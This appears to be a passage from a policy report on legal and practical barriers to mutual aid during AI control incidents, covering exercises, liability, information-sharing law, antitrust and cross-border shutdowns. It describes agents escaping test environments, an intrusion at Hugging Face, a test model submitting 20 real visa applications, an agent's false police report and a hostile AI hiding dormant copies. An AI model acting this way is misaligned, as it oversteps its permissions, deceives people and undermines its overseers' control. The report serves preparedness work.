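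RAND has since used the same format for an AI-generated virus, in ten exercises with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). Its European exercises were closer to the attacks of 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model called FlowGPT, which a government had funded and criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials, playing cabinet ministers, had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had promoted. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

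Without agreed thresholds, the ministers spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no overview of which essential systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide whom to help first. They relied on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Any pool with more victims than teams would also have trouble deciding whom to help first, and its teams would sit idle while the members argued.

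The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation in April 2025 began with unclear intelligence about an AI system that might have escaped its developer's control. Players took the roles of American agencies and foreign governments. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one player, Peter Huang, as concluding that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. This is one participant's opinion, but it agrees with what RAND's players said.

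Less public information is available about other recent exercises. In a July 2026 war game about a crisis over Taiwan, members of Congress discussed how to respond to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. The US government's National Level Exercise includes the Edison Electric Institute, whose members already lend each other security staff, so it could show whether a working aid program can handle many victims at once. But according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress, a Congressional Research Service report found that the exercise's results are not public and that the federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons across its national exercises.

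No published AI exercise appears to have tested an incident in which a single cause affects many companies at once, and they ask each other for responders but find that everyone is busy.

### The Athens Roundtable: capacity on paper

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* has a section headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". The report describes a discussion of serious AI incidents among 36 experts from 12 countries, without attributing remarks to anyone. They met in London on December 4, 2025, at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the law. They came from governments, frontier developers, AI safety institutes, universities, civil society groups, and international bodies including the OECD.

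According to the nonprofit's report, many organizations have plans for AI incidents that they have never tested. Staff may be untrained, or trained so long ago that they have forgotten what they learned or the technology has changed. Organizations may not have identified the other teams and companies they depend on, or tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. By contrast, emergency exercises are compulsory in aviation and nuclear safety. The report recommends that governments require developers to demonstrate their response capacity before releasing a high-risk system, and that regulators run exercises involving several organizations.

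The finding comes from discussion, not an inspection of anyone's plans, and The Future Society does not present it as a consensus. Outsiders can't check it because The Future Society names no organization whose plan failed. Still, Britain's health service had this problem during the WannaCry attack. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky describe a smaller example from their experience with cyber exercises, which showed that the written procedures left out some people inside and outside the organization who needed to be involved.

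In the worm calculation, a pool that planned to start after 30 hours would start too late if such gaps meant it spent six more hours looking for the right people. Its members could check for such gaps beforehand by calling every number on their list on a Saturday night and asking how many teams could start within an hour. They could then repeat the exercise, assuming their usual AI model and cloud provider were unavailable.

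## What stops organizations from helping one another?

A member of a mutual aid pool may refuse to help even when it can be reached and has a team free, because its lawyers expect a lawsuit, its security staff want to protect its secrets, or its executives see no reason to help a competitor. The organization in trouble may also decide not to ask for help. An agreement made beforehand can resolve some of these problems, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind a court, a regulator or a foreign government.

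### Who pays if a helper breaks something?

Suppose a hospital in Ohio asks a cloud company for two engineers because an AI agent is moving through its network. One engineer disconnects the wrong server, and the hospital loses a week of test results. The hospital could sue the cloud company for negligence, and so could patients whose treatment was delayed. Since the company earns nothing from the visit, its lawyers may tell the engineers not to go, or to give advice by phone without touching the hospital's systems.

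US states' Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency, but they mostly cover first aid. There appears to be no general equivalent for cyber responders. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 comes closest. It shields unpaid volunteers for charities and public bodies from claims over ordinary carelessness, but it doesn't shield the organization, and an engineer on a company's payroll may not count as a volunteer. Michigan's protection covers only the state's own volunteer corps.

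The main federal law on cybersecurity cooperation, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, leaves the same gap. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies for monitoring systems or sharing threat information in line with the Act, but it doesn't cover repairs. The cloud company could tell the hospital about the agent's traffic without much risk, but it would have no such protection if its engineer deleted the wrong files.

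A standing agreement can fill part of the gap by having the hospital accept the risk of honest mistakes, as US states do under their compact and as the nuclear assistance treaty provides. But the patients never signed the agreement, so they could still sue. A legislature could remove that right, though people harmed by a careless helper might then get nothing. It would be fairer for members of a pool to pay into a compensation fund. In the United States, a small tax on each vaccine dose pays for a similar fund, which compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The pool's fund could probably cover an occasional mistake involving the wrong server, but a faulty repair copied to hundreds of hospitals could empty it.

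### What the 2015 Act covers, and for how long

CNAS (2026) credits the 2015 Act with reassuring companies that they could legally pass on warnings about threats that they used to keep private. But the Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). Since then it has depended on short-term extensions, the latest of which ends on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035.

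Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul first wants a ban on government efforts to make social media companies restrict speech. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that sharing hadn't changed much, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. A mutual aid pool for AI incidents would also be a new organization.

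Whether the Act covers a control incident depends on what the agent did. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security of a system or the information in it. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, so the intrusion at Hugging Face would probably qualify. A lawyer could still argue that an agent trying to solve a test was not making an effort to harm anything.

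Other control incidents probably fall outside the Act. In one example, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), an Anthropic test model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department. No computers were compromised. NIST, NSA and CISA would count such unauthorized communications as possible control incidents. But according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the Act covers AI information only if it qualifies as a defensive measure or a cyber threat indicator, which is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a security weakness.

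The table applies these definitions to what a developer or victim might want to share. No court appears to have tested them on a control incident.

| Information | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| Network addresses and malicious code an agent used | Yes |
| The method an agent used to leave its test environment | Probably, as a way of defeating a security control |
| The names of victims | In some circumstances, for example to warn them |
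| An agent's complete prompts and reasoning | Only the parts needed to describe the threat |
| An agent's false report to the police | Probably not |
| Any of these, sent to a foreign government | No, although sharing may still be lawful |

The sender must also remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. State and local governments don't get the protection from lawsuits unless they are providing a utility service such as water or power, so a city hall would face a greater risk of being sued than a private company that shared the same indicators.

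Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, and suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works on an update. This is probably the most realistic plan. The update could add control incidents and near-misses, which would protect a report like the one on the visa applications. But Congress has failed for more than a year to agree on a long renewal of the old text, and a wider definition would give lawmakers more to argue about, including how much customer data companies could pass to the government.

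### A frank report can become evidence

A victim's responders will want to know what the agent did and when the developer's staff first noticed. In July, an honest answer from OpenAI would have included the June alert about a test that its staff let continue. This would have helped Hugging Face understand the agents, but also helped anyone who wanted to sue OpenAI. Hoefer describes this as a general problem, because a report that explains exactly what failed is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits.

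Companies often try to keep an investigation's findings out of court by having their lawyers hire the investigators. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to share a report on a large data breach with customers who were suing it. Capital One argued that the security firm Mandiant had prepared the report for the bank's lawyers. But the bank already had Mandiant on retainer for the same kind of work, and the court found that it would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. Reports produced under a mutual aid agreement could also be hard to keep out of court, because the agreement arranges the work before anyone expects a lawsuit.

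Under the 2015 Act, a company that gives threat information to the federal government keeps any legal privilege it had, and regulators generally can't use the information to take action against it. The privilege rule doesn't cover information that one company gives another, which is how most mutual aid would work. The U.S. Code also lets federal officials use the information they receive to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and the theft of trade secrets.

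Aviation has a better model. Nobody can use the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the underlying facts remain available. A similar law for AI incidents could keep an engineer's early guess about the cause out of court while letting the victim obtain the AI agent's logs. Those logs may be hard to understand without the engineer's explanation, though, so the victim would probably have to pay for an expert. A company might also share embarrassing documents during the response to keep them out of court, unless the law covered only messages written for the response.

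### What may competitors agree to do?

If three cloud providers agree to cut off the same customer, they could face a claim that they organized a boycott, which US antitrust law restricts. The 2015 Act offers more protection here than it does against negligence claims. Its antitrust exemption covers private companies that share information or give each other "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat, so a cloud provider could lend an engineer to a rival. It doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging prices and plans for future competition. The providers would be safest if they shared the evidence and each decided separately whether to isolate the account.

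US authorities have long been relaxed about this kind of cooperation. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a proposed program for sharing cybersecurity information among energy companies and raised no objection. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

A joint pause in AI development is much riskier. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require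 an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether companies need clearer guidance.

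An emergency shutdown is easier to defend than a pause because it can be short and aimed at a particular danger. Suppose three developers learn that the same flaw lets their agents escape. Each can stop its own agents as soon as it gets the warning, without promising the others anything. An agreement that none would restart until all three were ready would begin to look like a limit on competition, because the first to finish its repairs would have to hold back a working product. While the consumers' lawsuit was pending, a developer's lawyers might hesitate even over a shutdown without such an agreement.

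EU competition law has no general exemption for cybersecurity cooperation like the one in the 2015 Act. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement restricts competition, and they can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue if they get it wrong. EU cybersecurity law encourages organizations to exchange threat information, but the rules for banks require them to follow competition guidelines when they do. However, in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Commission assured drug makers by letter that their plan to cooperate on shortages of hospital medicines raised no competition concerns under the circumstances.

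During the same period, the US agencies promised to answer companies' questions within seven days. This was unusually quick for them, but an agent could do a lot of damage in a week. A pool should therefore ask both authorities to review its rules before an incident. A favorable letter would cover only the plan the pool had described and wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### Weights, customer files and classified warnings

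A CERT that wants to know whether an AI agent left a hidden way back into a hospital's systems may ask the developer for a copy of the model. Few developers would agree, because anyone who copied the model's parameters could run it without permission. The CERT usually doesn't need a copy, because the developer's staff can run the CERT's tests on their own computers and send back the results. But the CERT then has to trust a company with an interest in the results. An outside evaluator who already has access to the model could watch the tests, if one is available at short notice.

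The hospital's logs also contain confidential information, such as patients' names. The hospital could sign a confidentiality agreement like the utilities' and replace the names with codes before sharing the logs. But an agent may have hidden stolen passwords in the same files, so removing too much could remove the evidence.

Classified information is harder to share. Suppose a US intelligence agency knows which flaw the agent is using, but nobody at the hospital has a security clearance. US law requires agencies to develop procedures for promptly sharing classified threat indicators, but the recipients normally need clearances, which usually take months to get. In April 2013, the FBI avoided this delay by giving scores of bank executives temporary clearances to brief them on attacks against their websites. A pool could arrange permanent clearances for two or three people at each member.

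This still leaves out many of the people who would do the work. Foreign citizens generally can't get US clearances, and AI developers employ a lot of them. A cleared manager might also have to tell engineers to shut down a system without explaining why. The engineers would be more likely to trust the order if the government also released an unclassified list of steps.

### Who may switch off an agent in another country?

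Suppose an agent is attacking the Ohio hospital from a rented server in Brazil, and neither its developer nor the server's provider has cut it off. The hospital's responders may be tempted to break into the server and delete the agent.

US law limits how organizations can help one another. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company may take defensive measures on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice explain that the Act doesn't authorize "hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's systems. Other countries have their own laws against hacking. Brazil does, for example, so a US exemption wouldn't fully protect responders who accessed systems there.

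| Where the agent is running | Who can normally stop it | Whose consent an outside helper needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own computers abroad | The developer | The developer's |
| A rented server | The provider or its customer | Whichever of them controls the system, in writing |
| A household device | The owner, or local police with legal authority | The owner's |
| A foreign government's computer | That government | That government's |

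Governments have somewhat more freedom than companies, but they disagree about how much. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law forbids coercive interference in another country's affairs but has no separate rule against violating its sovereignty through cyber operations. France took a stricter view in 2019, saying that another state's unauthorized intrusion into French systems could violate French sovereignty. The Budapest Convention lets police obtain stored data from abroad with the consent of someone who has the right to disclose it, but this permission does not extend to disabling a program.

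A state could also plead necessity, a defense in international law for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm another country's essential interests. An AI agent shutting down power stations might pose a grave enough danger, but one stealing files from a company probably wouldn't. A government would have to judge whether the defense applied before it knew all the facts.

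Police have sometimes removed malware from computers abroad without asking each government involved. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled Retadup, a worm that had mostly infected computers in Latin America. The security company Avast had found a way to make the worm delete itself, and more than 850,000 copies did so when they contacted the server for instructions. No affected government appears to have objected publicly, probably in part because the police worked from a server in France and removing the worm did the computers' owners no obvious harm. This method would not work on an AI agent that takes no instructions from a central server.

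Governments could agree in advance to let each other take a few limited steps. For example, Brazil and the United States might agree that either country's CERT could ask a provider in the other to isolate a server for two hours, with immediate notice to the local authorities. The agreement would cover only the countries that signed it, and those that trust each other least would probably stay out. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on many devices, so a single country that refused to cooperate could allow the system to return.

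### Why a victim might not ask for help

A company that asks twenty organizations for help reveals to all of them that it is in trouble. One of them might tell a reporter, and customers might leave before the company has found out what happened. An AI developer would also reveal to competitors that it had lost control of its own agent. Potential helpers have a reason to hold back too. Mengesha argues that each would prefer someone else to pay for the response.

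A neutral coordinator could make it easier to ask for help by describing the problem to members without naming the victim. The US government's automated system for sharing threat indicators already hides the sender's identity from other participants unless the sender agrees to reveal it. But anonymity works better for warnings than for hands-on help, because responders have to know whose network they are entering. A company listed on a US stock exchange would also have to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material, so anonymity might delay publicity by less than a week.

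Asking for help may reveal a government's weakness to a rival. When the Russian nuclear submarine Kursk sank on August 12, 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on August 21 and found the compartment flooded. All 118 men died. The 23 who had survived the explosions probably died within hours, so faster help might not have saved them, but Russia didn't know that while it waited. When a small Russian submarine became tangled in nets and cables in the Pacific in August 2005, the navy asked for foreign help within about a day. A British robotic vehicle cut the submarine free, and all seven men aboard survived.

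A government dealing with an AI incident would face a similar choice. It could ask a friendly country first, or ask for a tool rather than a team, since a tool needn't give the lender access to the government's network. If only a company in a rival country could stop the AI agent, the government would have to decide how much to reveal, and it might well wait too long.

### Could emergency powers outlast the emergency?

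Some critics object to mutual aid arrangements themselves, because the largest developers could use emergency meetings to agree on standards that smaller competitors can't afford, or to delay products that threaten them all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. The objection is stronger against a broad exemption for slowing development than against lending a hospital two engineers, which restricts nobody's products. Even so, a mutual aid pool open only to the largest companies would protect their customers better, and a small developer might lose business as a result.

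Congress has allowed this kind of cooperation within limits before. In 1998 it passed a law to help companies prepare for the Year 2000 bug, which threatened programs that stored years as two digits. The law made it harder to use companies' honest warnings against them in court, and it exempted cooperation on the problem from antitrust law. The exemption did not cover price-fixing or boycotts, and it ended in July 2001. A law for AI incidents could have a similar end date, although there is no date after which everyone could agree that the danger from AI was over, as there was for the Year 2000 bug. A mutual aid pool could also admit any developer that met published security requirements, keep prices and release dates off the agenda, and publish a summary of each response.

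Another concern is that a government that can order providers to disconnect a rogue agent within an hour might use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Senator Paul's demand about social media comes from a related worry, that officials who contact companies about security may also pressure them over speech. Emergencies can also last for decades. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

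Britain's Civil Contingencies Act sets useful time limits on emergency regulations. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. An AI shutdown power could have similar time limits, apply only to named accounts or machines, and require a judge to review each order within a day or two. These limits would suit most of the incidents of 2026, which responders could contain by stopping particular agents. They would be poorly suited to Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures, such as shutting down power supplies, which would do most of their harm before a judge could read the order. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers are politically easy enough to install now, but that escalating against a hostile system would need authorization at the level of national security.
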